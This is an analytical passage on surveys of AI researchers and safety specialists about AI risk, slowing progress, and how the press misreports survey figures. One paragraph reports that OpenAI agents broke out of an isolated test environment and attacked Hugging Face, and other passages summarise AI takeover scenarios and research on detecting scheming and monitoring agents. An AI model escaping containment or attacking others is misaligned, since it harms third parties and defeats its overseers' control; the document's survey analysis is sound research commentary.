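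Respondents who prefer slower progress may still not support a law to slow it. The question was what would make people optimistic, and a respondent could welcome a slowdown that happened by itself but distrust any government that tried to impose one. The question also covers all AI progress, including work on medical scans and weather forecasts, so someone who wants only the most capable general systems to slow down has no obvious answer to give.

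Respondents were told to assume that all projects would change speed equally. This sets aside one of the main objections to slowing down, that more careful developers would lose ground to less careful ones. Respondents who chose "slower" might therefore oppose a slowdown by one company or country alone. But according to smartmania.cz, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate the need for coordination and could stop unilaterally.

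### After the summer of 2026

The ESPAI answers on pace date from December 2024, before the events that made slowing down a mainstream proposal within the industry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow improvements in the most capable AI when safeguards can't keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023, when he thought models were too weak to act coherently on their own.

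No survey on the scale of the ESPAI appears to have asked researchers about pace since then. The Cybernews poll did, but it had only 103 respondents, some of whom may have published only preprints, which aren't peer reviewed. About 44% were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America. Playtech doesn't report how many people Cybernews invited, so readers can't work out the response rate from its account.

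Of the respondents, 39.2% said development of the most advanced systems should slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages are consistent with 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102, which would leave 20 whose answers Playtech doesn't describe. Some of them may have wanted faster development.

According to Playtech's headline, almost 40% want a slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that "more than half" favor slowing or stopping, apparently based on the same poll. Adding those who wanted a pause brings the total to about 55%. With a margin of error of about ten points, the poll can't establish that a majority of researchers want to slow down or pause.

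About 22% of respondents said artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower bar than HLMI. Even so, 52.4% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

Opinions about AI that improves itself were similarly divided. About 26% said that AI can already speed up its own development by helping to create better versions of itself with little human involvement, and 21% expected this within two years. When asked whether such a system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, as with the "plausible" catastrophe in Michael and colleagues' survey of language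 researchers.

In the Cybernews survey, 55% wanted to slow down or pause, 21 points more than the 34% who preferred slower progress in the 2024 ESPAI. Random variation in a sample of 102 is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The events of 2026 are an obvious explanation, but differences between the surveys could also have raised the figure. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress in general would make people optimistic. Cybernews also offered a pause as an option, and its respondents may have been particularly interested in the subject. AI Impacts would need to repeat its question in the same words to find out whether researchers have changed their minds about pace.

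## Surveys of AI safety and governance specialists

Some researchers work full-time on AI safety or AI governance, the rules and institutions that might keep AI from causing serious harm. Surveys can ask them questions that most conference authors couldn't usefully answer. An expert on computer vision may have an opinion on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but has probably never compared five ways it could happen or considered whether a company should warn the government before releasing a model. The drawback is that people often go into this work because they already think the risk is serious.

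### Why a high response rate doesn't solve the problem

Much of the selection bias in surveys of AI safety and governance specialists arises years before the survey, when people choose their career, whereas the main concern in surveys of the wider field is who responds.

Suppose 1,000 AI researchers read the same arguments about AI risk. Afterwards, 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and 900 put it at 3%. If 30 from the first group and 9 from the second move into safety work, a survey that all 39 answer will have a median estimate of 30%, although 90% of the original 1,000 put the risk at 3%.

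Specialists may still be worth listening to, because they have had longer to find flaws in the arguments. Some have changed their minds. In a 2020 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, 69% of respondents said that since entering the field they had come to see its best-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI takes over the world, as less likely. However, some may have lowered their estimates because they decided that a different catastrophe would come first.

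### Two surveys published in 2021

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 people at safety and governance organisations to take their survey in August 2020, and 75 answered. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, or had recently left OpenAI. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger 2021) reports 44 responses.

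Bensinger asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. Clarke and his co-authors asked about an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

| Survey | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger | Loss because humanity does too little technical safety research | 20% | About 30% |
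| Bensinger | Loss because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | About 40% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years | 5% | 12% |

The specialists disagreed widely. One of Bensinger's respondents answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one in his first question. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations answered above 10% to that question.

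The 10% median in the earlier survey is only twice the 5% that the wider field gave in 2016 and 2022. The gap might have been smaller if both groups had been asked about the same event, because the specialists' question also covered futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently short of its potential. A larger gap would not have been surprising, since people who worry about AI risk are more likely to go into AI safety and governance.

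Bensinger's 30% is harder to explain. His second question covered only AI that doesn't do what people intended. The other survey also covered war and deliberate misuse, so its figure should have been higher. MIRI's staff account for part of the difference. They gave a mean of 80% on Bensinger's second question and made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. But without those five, Bensinger's mean would fall only from about 40% to 35%.

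The format and wording of the questions probably affected specialists' answers too, as wording does in surveys of other researchers. Bensinger's respondents typed in a number, whereas the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%. Bensinger suggested that such a list makes low answers look normal. His own wording may have pushed answers up, since "drastically less than it could have been" could describe a future far better than the present, as one respondent pointed out.

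Clarke and his co-authors also asked what the chance of catastrophe would be if people aligned with effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose from 10% to 25%. Many respondents belonged to or worked closely with those movements, so they had a reason to rate that work highly.

The main purpose of the 2020 survey was to find out which scenarios specialists thought most likely. It asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the chance that each of these had happened:

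- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people permanently lose control to them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans far more destructive.
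- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale where 0 meant choosing answers at random and 6 meant being as certain as about a fair die.

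This makes it hard to turn shared concern into policy. Checking customers' identities might stop a terrorist from using a model to design a weapon, but it wouldn't help if the model itself were seeking power.

### What specialists think AI companies should do

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked specialists for their views on 50 things that companies trying to build AGI could do to reduce risk. They invited 92 people and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at such companies, which the survey took to include Microsoft and Meta. Others worked in academia, think tanks or nonprofits.

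Respondents rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% of respondents supported each practice, and 49 of the 50 had majority support.

| Practice | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 |
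| Hire outsiders to attack a model and find its weaknesses (red teaming) | 1.8 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
| Let other companies' researchers scrutinise a model | 0.7 |
| Don't deploy models much more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

98% of respondents agreed with each of the top five statements. But the statements were vague, and none mentioned costs. One was that companies should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", which is hard to oppose because respondents could decide for themselves what counted as appropriate. Schuett and colleagues suspect that more specific statements would have received less support. They also acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew when choosing whom to invite.

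Company staff gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than respondents in think tanks and nonprofits (1.36) or academia (1.16). Schuett and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because of how they tested it. Their test counts how often a rating from one group is higher than a rating from another. The 25 company staff and 13 academics form only 325 pairs of people, but the reported count is 325,295, so the test must have treated each rating as independent. Each person supplied about 45 ratings, so a few employees who gave unusually high ones could account for much of the gap.

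Company staff were less supportive than other respondents of some practices that would constrain companies most. Their mean rating for notifying a government was 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics. Their mean rating for pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities was 1.4, compared with 1.9 among everyone else. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

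Companies were already following some of the popular practices in 2023. OpenAI had commissioned an outside group to test GPT-4 for risky behaviour before release, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used red teaming. But Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

In July 2023, leading American companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made several of the practices legal duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect their models against theft, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also tell the European Commission when they have such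 a model, a duty that resembles one of the survey's less popular proposals. The Act itself doesn't require an outside audit.

Outside checks matter because governments may be unable to verify companies' claims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* reports a survey of 111 civilian officials, military officers and other specialists. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a key finding was that the US government can't verify what frontier companies claim. Respondents also worried that relying on the industry's expertise would let companies shape the rules in their favour. The respondents had careers in national security, so they are less likely to have entered their field out of concern about AI, although 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

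### The MIT Delphi study

The MIT Delphi panel answered over three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2026, reports that the 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

In September 2025, each expert rated the risks they knew about and could explain their ratings. In October, they saw charts of everyone's answers along with the anonymous explanations, and could revise their own answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher needn't defer to a famous one. The repeated rounds also let people correct their answers if they misunderstood a question. But the survey software filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time and may have discouraged people from changing them.

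For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, which is far below extinction. The 2022 forecasting tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

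The financial threshold is lower still. The researchers raised it from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. If experts added up losses over the five years, a type of fraud costing $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion without any sudden disaster.

Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies do nothing new about AI risk, and in the other they take practical, cost-effective measures. The table shows the mean chance of catastrophe for six of the risks.

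| Risk | Business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

There are several reasons not to take these percentages literally. Someone with no idea who spread the points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest figures in the table. The panel's open recruitment may also have attracted unusually worried people. The researchers could trace 163 of the 272 experts to direct invitations or colleagues' nominations, so the other 109 came through a public self-nomination form or other outreach. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this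 problem and adds that experts, who rated only risks in their own specialities, may be especially concerned about those risks. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

The study also doesn't give an overall chance of catastrophe, which depends on how much the risk categories overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But an AI-designed virus could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so experts may have counted the same disaster several times. If every catastrophe they imagined fell within the category they rated most likely, the overall chance would be about 22%.

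The rankings are probably more useful than the percentages, though the top four risks had almost identical severity scores. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, so no single risk dominated. The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they placed the most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable.

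### Which research to fund first

Surveys of the wider field show that most researchers want more work on safety, but they don't show which kinds of work. In *Expert Survey*, a 2025 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research. Of the 515 people invited, 53 (about 10%) responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

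Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of economic damage, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

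| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
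| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few raters, the exact order means little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it 4 instead of 5, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have fallen to third. The score for monitoring AI agents is the most reliable, since nine people rated it.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. This is not very surprising, because they rated areas in their own fields and the organisers had recruited many of them for their key papers on those areas. A funder would learn more if specialists also rated fields they don't work in.

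The general preference for testing is more credible than the ranking, because six of the ten highest-scoring areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Eight other areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including protecting a model's files from theft and understanding how a model reasons internally. The low tractability scores mean only that $10 million over two years probably wouldn't achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for the security work.

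## How the press has reported the surveys

Most errors in coverage of the surveys come from shortening the questions. Someone shortens a question to make it easier to say aloud, other people repeat that version, and a headline writer shortens it again. Some critics made new errors when they tried to correct these.

### "The AI Dilemma"

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, released a recording of a talk they had given to media organisations and heads of institutions. The first takeaway listed on the page for the Center's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. In the talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, Harris and Raskin compared this to boarding a plane when half the engineers who made it say there is a 10% chance that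 everybody goes down.

The figure came from the 2022 ESPAI question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which received 162 answers with a median of 10%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that this meant 81 people had answered 10% or more, according to the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*.

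Harris and Raskin got the share, the percentage and the cause right, but they left out "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and described half of the respondents as half of all AI researchers. They also used the higher of two results. Another 149 people answered a version of the question without the phrase about control, and their median was 5%.

Other people then changed the claim further. Mathias Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes a version by the physicist Max Tegmark. The final change appeared in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*.

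| Version | Claim | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey | Half of 162 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from loss of control | – |
| Harris and Raskin's talk | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from loss of control | No disempowerment; respondents became researchers |
| Tegmark in *Time* | Half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction | No mention of control |
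| Harari, Harris and Raskin in *The New York Times* | The survey question had over 700 respondents | Total for the whole survey replaced the total for the question |
| BroBible headline | Half of AI researchers believe AI could cause extinction | No 10% |

Tegmark's version is harder to defend than the original, because the median answer to the question that didn't mention control was 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. Many readers will have understood BroBible's headline to mean that half of researchers expect extinction. But if "could" means any chance at all, the headline is an understatement, because only 25% of respondents to the 2022 question on the long-run value of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero.

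The presenter Lester Holt gave a better version of the talk's claim in an NBC interview with Harris and Raskin, transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*. He said that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the question on the value of HLMI, where 48% of 559 people answered 10% or more. Holt's claim is almost as striking as the one in the talk and is based on more than three times as many answers.

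### What the critics got wrong

Sundin objected that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered the question about control, which he called a response rate of 4%. He also calculated that those 162 were 22% of the 738 people who took the survey, and called that low.

Both calculations treat people who never saw the question as if they had refused to answer it. AI Impacts' software showed each extinction question to a random subset of respondents, so the response rate that matters for non-response bias is the survey's 17%. Asking fewer people does make the result less precise. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so if every respondent had been asked, the share answering 10% or more could plausibly have been anywhere from 42% to 58%.

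Weiss-Blatt was more careful on this point, writing in Techdirt that AI Impacts asked only a small percentage of people the extinction questions. But she also called the claim in the talk simply false, which goes too far because the claim got the main numbers right.

The misunderstanding persisted, and Grace answered it in the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025. She writes that in the 2023 survey, 97% of respondents answered the question on the value of HLMI and 95% answered one of the three extinction questions. She adds that the three can support a single conclusion, because someone who gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or disempowerment within a century, or from loss of control alone, must also give at least 5% to the same outcome at any time and from any AI-related cause. This holds as long as people answer consistently.

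Sundin's other objections hold up better. He was right that authors at two conferences don't represent all AI researchers, and that "over 700" was the wrong number. He also disliked the comparison with a plane, because nobody has built the machine or knows how to. He wrote that asking about its dangers now is like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. An aircraft engineer who gives a 10% chance of a crash has presumably seen test results, whereas the survey respondents were guessing about a technology that didn't exist. Their 10% is therefore less reliable, but that doesn't mean the true risk is lower.

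### "A 5% chance" in January 2024

When the 2023 results came out, AI Impacts wrote that the median respondent put the chance of "human extinction or similar" at 5% or more, and that between a third and a half of participants put it at 10% or more. Many outlets reduced this to one number. The best example is Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, whose first sentence adds that AI would "become uncontrollable". No survey question produced that result. The question about losing control of AI had a median of 10%, and all three extinction questions also counted disempowerment.

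Near the top of *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Felton (2024) similarly reported that "overall" researchers put the odds at around five percent. VentureBeat led with a different figure, reporting that respondents saw "at least a 10% chance" of severe disempowerment or even extinction. Further down, it explained that only about half of respondents had given an answer that high.

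Both versions present a range of individual guesses as a shared conclusion. The researchers did not agree on 5%, and 47% of those asked the general question put the chance at 10% or more. "Half of respondents put the chance at 5% or more" is about as short and doesn't suggest agreement.

These reports also omit disempowerment. In the FAQ, Grace accepts that "risk of extinction" can mislead readers. Her own shorthand, "extinction or similar", is only two words longer than "extinction".

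TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile from September 2024, correctly reported that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". But it wrongly said that the date for a 10% chance of machines outperforming people, 2027, was a decade earlier than in the previous survey. The date that had moved by more than a decade was the one for a 50% chance.

### The critical coverage

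Later in January 2024, Scientific American interviewed several researchers who thought the survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take part, objected that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and that almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. The question on the value of HLMI does require that assumption. But the assumption can't have produced that question's 5% median, because the three extinction questions don't require it and their medians were at least as high.

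Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do by then, or when this would happen. One question does specify a cause, human inability to control AI, but that covers everything from a sudden takeover to a slow loss of influence, so two respondents who both answered 5% may have had quite different events in mind.

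Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts hadn't included two leading conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation to take the survey, and guessed that it attracts junior people who get less e-mail. Highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, though it isn't clear that this changed the results.

Other critics focused on funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that views at AI Impacts vary more than people think. She also said that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, though not to the exclusion of other concerns. Her reply doesn't show that the questions are neutral, but AI Impacts publishes the questionnaire, so readers can judge the wording for themselves.

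The headline on this article was *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The subheading read only that the survey "may have been biased". That is a fairer summary, because none of the critics showed that different wording or a different sample would have produced lower risk estimates.

Breezy Scroll quoted Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University, who said that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record" of predicting breakthroughs. The article also mentioned research from 2012 in which experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than those of non-experts. This is a good reason not to report 5% as the actual risk, though it doesn't cast doubt on whether many researchers are worried.

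### Old answers reported as new

Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* said researchers had released the survey "this month". It didn't mention that respondents had answered the survey two years earlier, or that the results had been public since January 2024. It also called the survey the largest to date, although O'Donovan and colleagues had by then published a larger one.

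PYMNTS could have told readers that the 2047 forecast dated from 2023. The journal's summary of the paper contains the phrase "in 2023", though a hurried reporter could easily miss it. The mistake mattered because AI Impacts had already collected the next set of answers, in December 2024. Those answers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042, a figure PYMNTS couldn't have known.

PYMNTS also gave only the HLMI date in its headline. Its text included 2116, the date for automating every occupation, but attributed the difference to a "long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". Both questions are about when automation becomes feasible, so such a lag can't explain the difference, which remains an unexplained inconsistency in the answers.

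Adamczewski's check of 20 articles found that the press more often leaves out the later date altogether. For example, BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction* quoted the paper's summary on the 2047 date, said that things get "even more scary", and resumed quoting at the passage on extremely bad outcomes. It left out the forecast for occupations, which comes between those two passages.

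AI Impacts is partly to blame for this habit. In August 2022, it published the HLMI date of 2059 before it had analysed the answers on occupations. It warned that this date would probably be earlier than an overall estimate from the survey, but news stories rarely include such warnings.

### The 2024 wave and the warnings of September 2026

The results of the December 2024 survey came out in September 2026, but several writers avoided the earlier mistake about dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gave the field date, noted that the answers were more than 18 months old, and included the dates for both tasks and occupations. smartmania.cz also said that the answers came from December 2024. The AI Impacts website wrongly calls this wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 wave was much larger.

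The results appeared in the same month as warnings from people inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% "within the next decade".

Some writers confused these two deadlines, roughly 2030 and 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's estimate as a chance of extinction "this decade", although the article itself quotes his wording. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that the 10% makes a personal opinion sound scientific, but then misreports the figure as a forecast for 2030.

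Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put Hubinger's number in context by listing estimates from other famous people, including 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. The Los Angeles Times explainer cited no survey of researchers. Famous people's estimates are a poor guide to what researchers in the field think. Grace had told TIME two years earlier that anyone who looks only at the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter gets "quite a different picture".

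NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* referred to "surveys of AI researchers" without naming one. It then said the MIT panel had found a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, but the study gave a separate figure for each kind of risk and no overall figure. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, preferring it because the institute checks its forecasters' accuracy over time.

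Portfolio and smartmania.cz used the ESPAI to set a broader sample beside the insiders' warnings. That is sensible, but a reader could easily take Hubinger's "over 10%" and the survey's median of 10% for nearly the same estimate. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, while the survey question also included disempowerment and gave most respondents no time limit. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance within a century and that the risk is the same every year, their estimate for the first decade is about 1%.

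Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reported the spread of the 2024 answers as well as the median. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concluded that the field "can't agree on anything", which is too strong, since about three-quarters put the chance at 1% or higher. But readers could check his conclusion against the spread, which they couldn't have done with the median alone.

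### What an accurate report should include

- The wording of the question, including "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" where it applies. A report that gives the date for automating every task should also give the one for every occupation.
- The date when people answered, as well as the date of publication.
- The number of people who answered that particular question, and the response rate for the survey as a whole.
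- The median and some measure of spread, such as the range of the middle half of answers.

A news story can report the extinction results from the 2024 wave in three sentences. In December 2024, 1,489 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues answered one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and about a quarter answered 25% or more. Roughly one in ten of the people invited took the survey.
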